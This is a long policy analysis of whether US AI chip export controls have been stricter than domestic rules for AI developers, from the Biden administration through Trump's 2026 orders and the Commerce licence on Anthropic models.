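# Strict chip controls abroad, light AI rules at home: United States policy under Biden and after

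## Export licences, domestic reports and the claim of unequal strictness

Between October 2022 and January 2025, President Joe Biden's administration created two sets of rules for artificial intelligence (AI). The *chip controls* restricted the sale of advanced chips used to build AI models, and of the tools for making them, to China and certain other countries. The *domestic duties*, which applied to companies developing AI in the United States, consisted of voluntary commitments and, from October 2023, an obligation to report to the government on the largest models. No American company needed federal permission to train a model or release one to the American public.

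The *stringency gap* is the difference between how tightly the government restricts foreign access to AI chips and how tightly it restricts American AI developers. President Donald Trump changed both sets of rules after returning to office on 20 January 2025. Observers disagree about whether the gap remained after these changes, and some doubt that it was ever meaningful to measure.

### Why chips matter for training AI

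A chip, or semiconductor, is generally smaller than a postage stamp and has billions of components that store, move and process data, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. AI developers need specialised chips in bulk. To train a model, a developer feeds it data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it to improve its outputs. Those numbers are the *model weights*, and anyone who has a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. Each adjustment is simple arithmetic, but training is difficult because it takes so much of it. People in the field call this quantity *compute*.

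Biden's main order on AI was the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), or Executive Order 14110. Its *reporting threshold*, the amount of compute above which a developer had to report a model, was 10²⁶ operations for most models. A single Nvidia H200, a powerful data-centre chip, performs on the order of 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it would need about three thousand years to reach that threshold. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second, equal to roughly 100,000 of those chips. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the threshold in a little under twelve days, though real clusters run below their theoretical maximum and would take longer. A developer without access to tens of thousands of chips therefore cannot train the largest models in a useful time.

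A government can restrict chips more easily than research ideas or model weights because chips are physical goods that somebody has to ship. Research ideas cross borders in published papers, and a thief can copy model weights like any other file.

### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations, and most of its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under Biden, BIS also ran the domestic AI reporting scheme.

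A seller begins with the Commerce Control List, which names controlled items. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2022) announced rules adding advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to the list. Listing does not by itself stop a sale. Licensing policy depends on the destination, end use and end user, so a chip may need a licence for one buyer but not another (Congressional Research Service, 2022). The buyer's parent company also matters. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply a company with headquarters in China, even if the chips go to a third country.

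If a sale needs a licence, the seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and waits for a decision. BIS chairs the review, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy take part. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists what applicants must certify for one class of chip sales to China. Among other conditions, the sale may not cause a delay for any American customer, total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must check the chips' performance. A foreign buyer may also need a licence to pass controlled chips on.

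The outcome of a licence application depends in large part on the review policy. Under *case-by-case review*, officials weigh each application on its facts. Under a *presumption of denial*, they refuse unless the applicant shows good reason otherwise. In October 2022, BIS applied a presumption of denial to equipment going to Chinese-owned advanced chip factories in China, and case-by-case review to equipment going to those owned by multinational companies.

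A presumption of denial also deters some sellers from applying. When BIS moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year because it reasoned that companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. A count of refused licences therefore understates how much trade the policy stops.

The licensing system also covers *deemed exports*, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. The law treats each release as an export to the person's home country, so a company can make an export by showing a technical file to one of its own engineers, if the engineer is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. BIS can also send a company an *is-informed letter*, which imposes a licence requirement on that company immediately, without a public rulemaking. BIS does not publish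 these letters, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says they have often preceded broader public restrictions on chip sales to China.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic, an American AI developer, through an is-informed letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, recounts that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

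### A ladder of strictness

Government demands on a company fall roughly onto five rungs, from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Rung | What it means for the company | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | It makes a promise and breaks no law by dropping it | A supermarket chain pledges to cut the salt in its bread |
| Compulsory report | It must hand over information but may otherwise carry on | A household files an annual tax return |
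| Compulsory test | It must put the product through an examination | A driver takes the car for its yearly emissions check |
| Licence | It may not act until an official agrees | A bar obtains a liquor licence before it pours a drink |
| Ban | It may not act, and no official can give permission | A shop may not sell lead paint for use in homes |

A company with a reporting or testing duty may go ahead unless someone stops it, while a company that needs a licence must wait for permission. The distinction is less clear in practice. For example, if a car that fails an emissions check is barred from the road, the check works somewhat like a licence.

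The ladder ranks duties by their form, not by how burdensome they are. A licence that officials grant within a week to anyone who asks may burden a company less than a report that occupies its lawyers for months. The licence rung also covers a wide range of strictness, from routine approval to a presumption of denial, which is just short of a ban.

A rule's official label does not always settle how to classify it. In August 2026 the Trump administration completed a framework under which developers share powerful new models with the government before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The underlying order describes participation as voluntary, but Adam Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. He also notes that the government has not published the framework. That makes it hard to check what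 happens to a company that declines, which is the useful test of whether participation is voluntary.

### The claim, and a looser version of it

The claim examined here is that Biden policy applied the strictest forms of regulation to rivals and the lightest to American developers. On this view, from October 2022 to January 2025 the federal government required licences for Chinese access to advanced AI chips, with a presumption that officials would refuse them, while it asked American developers for voluntary commitments and required them to submit reports.

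The phrase "for rivals" describes the effect of the controls, but the legal duty to obtain a licence falls on the seller, which in this trade is often an American company such as Nvidia. Biden's chip controls were therefore a heavy burden on some American firms. The claim compares foreign access to chips with domestic development of models.

The looser claim that Washington banned chips for China while leaving American AI companies to police themselves is inaccurate on both counts. The chip "prohibition" was legally a licence requirement with a presumption of denial, as *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington research institute the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out. This is close to a ban, but officials can still approve exports, and a later administration can loosen the restriction by changing only the review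 policy.

The domestic half is less accurate. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of the largest models, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. The order did not make red-team testing compulsory. These tests are structured attempts to find dangerous abilities or flaws in a model. Until the government had issued guidance on them, the order called for the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to send. The passage on results under the later guidance could be read as assuming that tests would take place, but the order set no pass mark and gave no official the power to hold back a model that did badly.

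By agreement, OpenAI and Anthropic let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, examine major new models before and after release. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not cover every leading developer. The paper describes mandatory evaluation before release only as proposed legislation, so as late as July 2026 no general federal rule required it.

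### Three questions and the dates that bear on them

Arguments about the claim often treat three questions as one, though each needs different evidence. The first is whether the gap existed, which depends on the legal texts of 2022 to January 2025 and how officials applied them, whatever anyone intended.

Explaining the difference in strictness requires looking at motives and legal powers. BIS justified the first chip rules by citing China's use of advanced computing for weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses. That rationale may explain why the rules were strict, but it does not make them less strict. The explanation also depends on whether the law left Biden a stronger domestic option.

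Whether the gap in strictness between chip controls abroad and AI rules at home persisted after January 2025 depends on changes to both. Trump repealed Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, which loosened the domestic rules and, taken alone, widened the gap. JD Supra, a legal publisher, records that on 8 December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with a 25% fee for the government. This loosened the export controls and narrowed the gap.

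The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed the chip controls many times. Under Biden, it followed the 2022 rules with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). In the administration's last week, it issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) and the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing framework. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, and BIS never enforced it. The latest change is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the whole series since 2022 as an expansion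 "in fits and starts". Domestically, agreements outnumber rules, and Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reported that the vice president was still praising cooperation over regulation in September 2026.

| Date | Abroad | At home |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS announces the first chip rules | |
| July 2023 | | Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House |
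| 17 October 2023 | BIS tightens the chip rules | |
| 30 October 2023 | | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| August 2024 | | OpenAI and Anthropic agree to let NIST test new models |
| December 2024 | BIS extends the controls to advanced memory chips | |
| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule | |
| 16 January 2025 | BIS publishes new due diligence rules for chip manufacturing | |
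| 20 January 2025 | | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces H200 sales to China for a 25% fee | |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review | |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirms licences for Chinese-headquartered firms in third countries | |
| 2 June 2026 | | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with a voluntary 30-day review of new models |
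| 12 June 2026 | | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models |
| 30 June 2026 | | Commerce withdraws that requirement |
| August 2026 | | The administration completes its model-sharing framework |
| 29 September 2026 | | The White House unveils a "super intelligence" order and an industry accord |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to chips and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule | |

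There are three competing explanations of this record. On the *continuity view*, the gap in strictness between chip controls and domestic AI rules existed before 2025, and later policy kept its basic form. On the *rupture view*, policy after January 2025 broke with Biden's at home, abroad or both. On a third view, chip controls and domestic rules should not be compared on one scale because they serve different purposes.

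## The view that the imbalance began under Biden

The people who see continuity between Biden and Trump write for free-market magazines, foreign-policy institutes and university centres, and they do not all mean the same thing by it. Put together, their argument has four premises:

1. Between October 2022 and January 2025, licences and refusals governed China's access to advanced American AI chips.
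2. American developers faced only reporting duties and voluntary tests.
3. No Biden rule let the government stop a training run or a release inside the United States.
4. After January 2025 the Trump administration kept the same form: licences for chips, cooperation with developers.

If the first three premises are true, the stringency gap existed before Trump returned to office, and if the fourth is also true, it continued afterward.

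### Chips and developers before 2025

The argument fits October 2022 best. That month BIS announced the first chip rules, and the White House science office published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five principles on matters such as data privacy and algorithmic discrimination. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Technology Policy* (2024) points out that the blueprint was not legally binding. So American developers had a list of principles to consider, while anyone selling top-end AI chips to China needed a licence that officials would refuse by default. Doug O'Laughlin of the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis told The Wire China, a news magazine, how surprised people were that American firms were "not going to be selling AI chips [to China] at all".

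The firms still sold some chips to China. Nvidia, which could no longer ship its A100 and H100 there, designed two modified chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, and sold them until BIS banned those too in the October 2023 revision. According to The Wire China, Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024. The most direct objection to the first premise is that licences and refusals applied only to chips above a technical threshold, and a great deal of trade took place below it. Exports of chipmaking tools followed a similar pattern. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, the host Jordan Schneider told Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, that equipment exports had doubled after the controls began. Buchanan replied that the more aggressive option would have been close to a blanket ban on such equipment.

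However, China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21% to 13% over the same two years, which suggests that the controls reduced the company's sales there, although the figures do not separate AI chips from its other products. The premise accurately describes the rules for the best chips. Whether it also describes what Chinese buyers could get depends on how often BIS granted licences, how good the permitted chips were and how many banned chips smugglers brought in.

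The second premise is easiest to support for the first year, when developers had no AI-specific federal duties comparable to an export licence. Executive Order 14110 made reporting compulsory in October 2023, so the gap was probably widest in the twelve months before that. Even in May 2024, the Foreign Policy Research Institute noted that no existing model exceeded the order's reporting threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the executive order and the chip controls as the two main elements of Biden's framework for the most advanced AI, and calls the chip controls the "toothier part".

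Some commentators thought Biden's domestic AI rules were strict. Three days before Biden left office, Evenett, Fritz and Giardini (2025) wrote of his "strict approach to AI oversight" in *Tough on the outside, soft on the inside*. Their title fits the stringency gap, but "soft" refers to what they expected from Trump. Free-market critics made a similar complaint. Interviewed by Nicastro (2025) for *Will Trump Embrace the AI Future or Succumb to His Protectionist Impulses?*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute saw the reporting duty as typical of an administration that focused more on AI's risks than its benefits.

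These descriptions conflict less than they seem to. Evenett and colleagues list duties to share test results, measures on privacy and discrimination, and guidance for government use of AI. This programme was broad, and strict compared with having none, but nothing on the list required developers to obtain permission. The premise would fail if the reporting scheme had worked as a form of approval in practice, or if compliance had been so costly that companies changed what they built. The evidence to check is the record of what BIS collected from developers.

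### The power to stop a release

Executive Order 14110 gave no official the power to block a model. The Biden measure that came closest to doing so was the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered model weights as well as chips. It required a licence to export the weights of a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, if training had used more than a set amount of compute. Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes*, also by Jack Nicastro, quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute as saying that every model then in existence fell below that limit. A developer could still have trained a model above the limit in the United States and offered it to Americans, because the licence applied only to sending the weights abroad. BIS never enforced the rule.

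A harder objection is that Biden's officials may have had a legal power they did not use. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required licences for foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the deemed-export rules, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. If Commerce read the 2018 act correctly, the Biden administration had much the same power.

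Some evidence suggests that this restraint was a deliberate choice to spare American companies a burden. In a June 2026 discussion on ChinaTalk, a speaker who refers to the Biden administration as "we" said that officials had generally exempted most emerging-technology controls from the deemed-export rules because they worried about the effect on business in the United States. This is one person's recollection, and it concerns emerging technology in general.

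Commerce may have misread the act. Rasser calls the question unsettled and cites a Harvard Law Review analysis, according to which the software never leaves the country when a foreign national prompts a model on an American server. On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's statutory authority. The third premise is true as worded, since no Biden rule covered domestic training or release. The broader claim that Biden could not have stopped a release is doubtful, and depends on what the 2018 act and the Defense Production Act permit.

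Sources also disagree about how new the June 2026 letter was. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes it as the first time the United States had applied export controls to a model, while the speaker on ChinaTalk said Commerce had already regulated model exports under Biden. Both descriptions are correct if the first refers to enforcing a rule and the second to writing one.

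### What carried over after January 2025

The best support for the fourth premise is a prediction the Foreign Policy Research Institute made in May 2024, before the election. It expected either candidate to continue using export controls to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, and thought a returning Trump might end the use of the Defense Production Act to compel reports. Trump did end it, and he kept the chip controls. In January 2025, Evenett and colleagues similarly expected him to maintain and even intensify the limits on China while federal oversight at home receded.

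Other claims that Trump was continuing Biden's policy relied on the AI Diffusion Rule and became outdated when BIS abandoned it in May 2025. In *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes*, Nicastro objected that Trump was letting Biden's rule take effect despite promising to remove barriers to American AI. The Regulatory Review's *The United States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls* (2025) argued that Trump had reinforced the rule through an executive order on closing loopholes in export controls.

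A follow-up article in Reason reported that Commerce had replaced the rule with guidance on how chip manufacturers could comply with restrictions in place since October 2022. Trump discarded the controls that had covered most of the world but kept those aimed at China, which are the ones the first premise describes.

The evidence for continuity in domestic policy comes mainly from the form of later measures. The Congressional Research Service judged in July 2026 that Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to submit new models for voluntary review, "broadly appears to continue" the federal approach of voluntary benchmarks and evaluations, partnerships with industry and the use of powers that agencies already had. A year earlier, Whitford (2025), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, found "a certain continuity" in Trump's AI Action Plan on studying and testing advanced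 models, although Trump had presented the plan as a sharp contrast to Biden's "crazy rules".

The Congressional Research Service remark supports this view less than it seems to. It compares the new order with a long-standing federal habit of voluntary cooperation, and Biden's compulsory reports were the main exception to that habit. Because the new order leaves out those reports, it is closer to the older habit than to Biden's policy. The Congressional Research Service also noted that the emphasis had moved from AI safety, such as building human values into models, to security against threats like cyberattacks.

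The most direct objection to this view comes from events abroad and at home. In August 2025 the Trump administration lifted its own ban on selling Nvidia's H20 and a comparable AMD chip to China, in return for 15% of the proceeds. *Continuity in Competition* (2025), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, had already discounted the "supposed policy reversal" because it covered only less powerful chips. That reply was reasonable in July 2025 but became much harder to make in December, when Trump announced sales of the more powerful H200.

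At home, the objection is that cooperation was no longer voluntary by the summer of 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser record that the administration extended its restrictions from Anthropic to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government approved both companies' latest models before wide release, something "unthinkable just months ago". Constantin (2026) relays a Politico report in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that AI executives who had backed deregulation now called Trump's ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. Executives have an interest in saying so, and some of the complaint may be about unpredictability rather than strictness. Still, the June letter took a model away from its American users, which Biden's reporting scheme never did. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by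 necessity* that businesses and government users in allied countries also lost access, without warning.

Someone who argues that policy has been continuous since Biden can answer that the letter was an emergency measure and that Commerce withdrew it within the month. Whether that answer works depends on what happened afterward to a developer that declined to share a model before release, and on the terms on which BIS approved chip sales to China during 2026.

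### A gap that existed, a gap that both chose, and a single policy

"Continuity" between the two administrations can mean three things. The weakest claim is that chip controls were already stricter than domestic AI rules before 2025. A stronger claim is that both administrations chose this imbalance. The strongest is that their policies were the same in substance.

The first claim can be true while the third is false. If Trump had abolished every chip licence in February 2025 and required federal permission for every large training run, he would have reversed Biden's policy, but the gap of the preceding years would still have existed. Trump did change Biden's policy, though less drastically. Biden applied a presumption of denial to the best chips and required developers to submit reports. Trump dropped the reporting requirement and allowed the H200 to be sold to China for a fee. Both presidents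 kept licences on advanced chips for China and neither created a general licence for training, but the changes affected Chinese buyers of the H200 and American developers of very large models.

The claim that each president chose the imbalance needs evidence of alternatives he turned down. Biden's choice on chips is fairly well documented. His staff spent about two years preparing the controls, and one former Commerce official told The Wire China that they took the existing statutes and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". There is less evidence that he chose light domestic rules, because he may have lacked the legal power to do much more.

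Trump seems to have chosen a similar mix of strict controls abroad and light AI rules at home in his first term, which complicates the view that the imbalance began under Biden. His administration put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019. In 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from supplying Huawei. At home, the White House told agencies in a November 2020 memorandum to avoid a "precautionary approach" to AI, as Nicastro recounts. Biden added a control on a whole class of AI chips for a whole country, whereas Trump had mostly targeted named companies.

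Trump's second-term policy may not have been entirely deliberate. Some officials told The Wire China that the H20 deal reflected a vacuum inside the government after cuts to the National Security Council, rather than a change of strategy. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that tighter controls on chipmaking equipment are not a partisan issue and appear in Trump's AI Action Plan, but that the administration had not yet imposed them.

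Few who speak of continuity defend the strongest version of this view. The Foreign Policy Research Institute found "substantial and surprising overlap", but it compared Biden with Trump's *first* term and named the scope of Biden's AI order as a real difference. Takshashila Institution wrote of "robust policy continuity" in holding back China's technology, which concerns only the foreign half of the imbalance. *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) found continuity in the rules for federal agencies' own purchase and use of AI, which are weak evidence of what the government required of developers.

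Sacha Alanoca and Maroussia Lévesque drew a broader conclusion in a commentary for The Guardian in October 2025. *Don’t be fooled. The US is regulating AI* (2025), a notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, summarises their argument that the story of American deregulation is a misconception. Both administrations, they wrote, "have a track record of heavily shaping AI systems in their own way". The phrase "in their own way" allows for large differences in what each government did. Someone could accept their point that Washington intervenes under either president and still reject the idea that domestic policy was ever light.

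Graylin and Rosenwasser come closest to explaining the imbalance as a single strategy. They describe two "reflexes" in American policy, denying technology to rivals and refusing to regulate at home, and trace both to competition with China. On this reasoning, the United States must keep its best AI from Beijing and must not slow its own companies while Beijing races ahead. They think both assumptions are mistaken. Their account would explain why a gap might persist under presidents who disagree about much else, but they were describing mid-2026 and do not show that Biden's officials kept domestic rules light because of competition with China.

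## The view that 2025 was a break

Former Biden officials and the Trump administration both describe 2025 as the start of a different AI policy. They disagree about whether the new policy was better and about what changed. Some point to the reports that American developers no longer have to submit to the government, others to the chips that Chinese companies may now buy. The first change widened the gap between strict controls abroad and light rules at home, and the second narrowed it, so citing both does not strengthen the case that 2025 was a break.

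### Looser at home, looser abroad

The argument that the gap widened rests on the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, the order's main requirement for leading developers. They had to report on planned training runs as well as finished models, and disclose who held their model weights and how they protected them. Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148, according to a note to the US Code on the legal site Counsel Stack. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Where that would take time, agencies had to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

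None of this affected the chip controls, which BIS had issued under export law. Under Biden, developers of the largest models had to file reports, a requirement two rungs below the licence that chip exporters needed on the ladder of strictness. After the repeal, developers had only voluntary commitments, three rungs below a licence. The rungs are not equally spaced, so the count shows that the gap widened but not by how much.

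The argument that the gap narrowed rests on later events, and its strength depends on the chip. In July 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the government had promised to license H20 sales to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to talks with Beijing over rare earth minerals, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025). But Biden's rules had allowed those sales, so lifting Trump's own ban roughly restored the access China had when Biden left office.

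The price attached to export licences was new. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) accepts that the chips in the deal were unlikely to transform Chinese AI. It objects that the government could now use export licences as leverage in deals with private companies, "in many ways an unprecedented move". That is a break in method and has little bearing on the gap.

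The H200 is better evidence, because Biden's rules kept it from China and Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow its export there. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing called it six times better than the best chip available to China, though weaker than Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip, which Trump held back. But not every export rule loosened. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) includes an August 2025 decision to end a Biden-era exemption that had let some foreign chipmakers equip factories in China without licences. Anyone who thinks the controls became weaker overall has to weigh the H200 decision against these tighter rules on chipmaking equipment.

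If the United States loosened both its chip controls on China and its rules for American AI developers, the gap in strictness between them could have stayed about the same size. So accepting that 2025 was a break doesn't settle whether the gap lasted beyond Biden's presidency.

### What the two administrations say about each other

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, expected Trump to keep refining the chip controls, not loosen them. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he explained that Trump's first administration had pioneered this kind of restriction by blocking China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. He also said his own policy would not have allowed H200 sales. In The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, he admitted that every scenario in a classified simulation he had run of an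 AI race with China assumed the controls would stay in place, and said this may have been "a failure of imagination on my part."

Sullivan wants strict chip controls and domestic guardrails, and he thinks Trump weakened both. He told The Verge that the administration had "largely abandoned the safety agenda" at home and was solving China's biggest problem, a shortage of chips. But he credited Trump's AI Action Plan with continuing Biden's work on the risk that AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

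He also argued that the controls had cost Nvidia little, since its market value rose from under $400 billion in 2022 to several trillion dollars while they were in force. That growth shows how strong demand was elsewhere, but not what Nvidia would have earned if China had also been open.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, made a similar case for caution. *'Nvidia has done just fine'* (Combs, 2025) quotes him as saying that because the United States and its allies have such an advantage in computing power, "we should be careful where we send this". In a July 2025 New York Times essay, covered by Raw Story, he called Trump's chip policy a "profound mistake". The immediate dispute then was over the H20, which Biden had let Nvidia sell, so the essay is better evidence of what Buchanan wanted than of a change from Biden's policy. He told ChinaTalk that he wished the Biden administration had done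 more, and sooner, including on advanced memory chips.

Other critics saw the H200 decision as a reversal. *Reed & Congressional Colleagues Warn Trump’s U-Turn on AI Chip Sales*, from Senator Jack Reed's office, called it a "Colossal Economic and National Security Failure". Kei Koizumi, a White House science official under Biden, described it as "an abdication of responsibility for national security" in The Wire China's *Kei Koizumi on the U.S.-China AI Competition*. He objected mainly to the process, allowing that the decision might turn out to be right but saying officials had not done the work to find out.

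Matt Pottinger may be the most telling critic because he was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. He told a House committee that Congress should not treat the sales as a routine commercial matter, according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*. If he and Sullivan are right, Trump broke with his own earlier policy as well as with Biden's.

The Trump administration also claims a break, but it points to different rules. In a statement on X on 5 March 2026, the Commerce Department rejected any return to the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" (Freifeld, 2026). The department wanted instead to promote "secure exports of the American tech stack", and officials were discussing how to formalise the approach behind its chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had agreed to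 invest in the United States (Republic World, 2026).

The statement was a response to a leak. Bloomberg had obtained a draft rule that would have given Commerce's licensing office a large role in reviewing AI chip exports case by case, according to The Edge Singapore. People who knew the draft told Freifeld that it, too, seemed quite burdensome. The administration withdrew it the following week. Commerce did not return to worldwide licensing, but some officials had evidently considered something like it. In May 2026 GAO examined Commerce's decision not to enforce the old rule, and the law firm Pillsbury concluded that the rule was still legally in effect a year after Commerce had disowned it.

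Officials avoid describing the H200 policy as a break. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Nvidia argues that selling China less powerful chips keeps it dependent on the United States and discourages it from developing its own. Caputo and Curi (2026) say in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that this argument largely convinced Trump and Lutnick. By that account, Trump, like Biden, wants to keep an American lead over China but disagrees with him about how to do it.

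### Safety, civil rights and dominance

Another argument for a break is that the two presidents stated different aims. The first of the eight principles in Biden's order was that AI "must be safe and secure". Another tied AI policy to "advancing equity and civil rights", and the last promised work with allies on a common framework for managing AI's risks. Trump's replacement order states a single policy, which is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It also calls for AI free from "engineered social agendas", which reads as a rejection of the civil rights principle. In Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump takes credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on developers.

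The contrast is real, but selective quotation exaggerates it. Biden's order also said that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead". Trump's order of January 2025 names "human flourishing" among its goals. His July 2025 order on AI exports, reproduced in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), puts stronger relationships with allies beside "technological dominance". Export promotion was not new either. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes Biden's rule as an attempt to balance controlling technology with promoting American products and gaining leverage for deals between countries.

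The contrast is also mostly about domestic policy. The concern with safety and civil rights comes from Biden's order on AI development. His officials defended the chip controls on other grounds. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that they had cited uses such as nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and that the best defence of a lead in computing power is that it "buys us time".

The main reply to the argument from purpose is that a new purpose need not change what companies may do. On 19 January 2025, a developer planning a model above Biden's reporting threshold could train and release it without federal permission, but owed the government reports. Two days later, the developer still needed no permission, and the order that required the reports was no longer in force. Biden's civil rights principle bound federal agencies, so its repeal did not by itself remove any of the developer's duties. A Chinese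 company that wanted Nvidia's best chips could not expect a licence under either president.

The argument that purpose matters is a good one, at least for exports, because officials use judgement to decide licence applications, and their judgement depends on what they think the controls are for. The speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations briefing thought the government had come to treat chip sales more as commercial transactions and less as matters of national security. The H200 fits this description, since a new review policy was enough to allow sales that Biden's officials had blocked.

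The wording of policy changed most at home, where it had the least effect on what a company could lawfully build. There were no domestic licence decisions that a new purpose could influence.

### The turn of 2026

A single break in January 2025 also does not easily explain events in the spring and summer of 2026. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) described Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, as "a fundamental shift" from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called the order "a notable departure". Both were comparing the order with Trump's own earlier policy. Before he signed it, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* observed that he was reviving government review of models before release, a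 Biden-era idea that his own officials had mocked.

Tina Nguyen, the journalist who interviewed Sullivan for The Verge, wrote that the administration had "pulled a 180". According to The Week's *AI*, she gave three reasons: Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at hacking, had alarmed national security officials; other countries had begun to write their own AI rules; and David Sacks, the White House adviser who had pressed for an industry-friendly policy, had lost his post in March. If she is right, the change owed more to a new model and new personnel than to any plan dating from the inauguration.

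The turn was contested inside the White House. Trump pulled an earlier version of the order on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese models. According to Arnold & Porter, that draft would have asked developers to share models up to 90 days before release, and the final order cut this to 30. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made testing agreements with NIST under Biden, so the firm overstates the order's novelty when it writes that the order inserted the government into the development process "for the first time".

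Other lawyers saw no change of direction. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stressed that the order kept the administration's preference for voluntary cooperation and disclaimed any authority to create a licensing requirement. That reading is accurate, but Commerce imposed its licence requirement on Anthropic only ten days after Trump signed the order. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) notes that this fitted poorly with a policy of exporting American AI. The requirement did not formally contradict the order, because the disclaimer covers only the section on sharing new models and does not affect export law. Still, a company that relied on the order's promise of voluntary cooperation would have misjudged its position.

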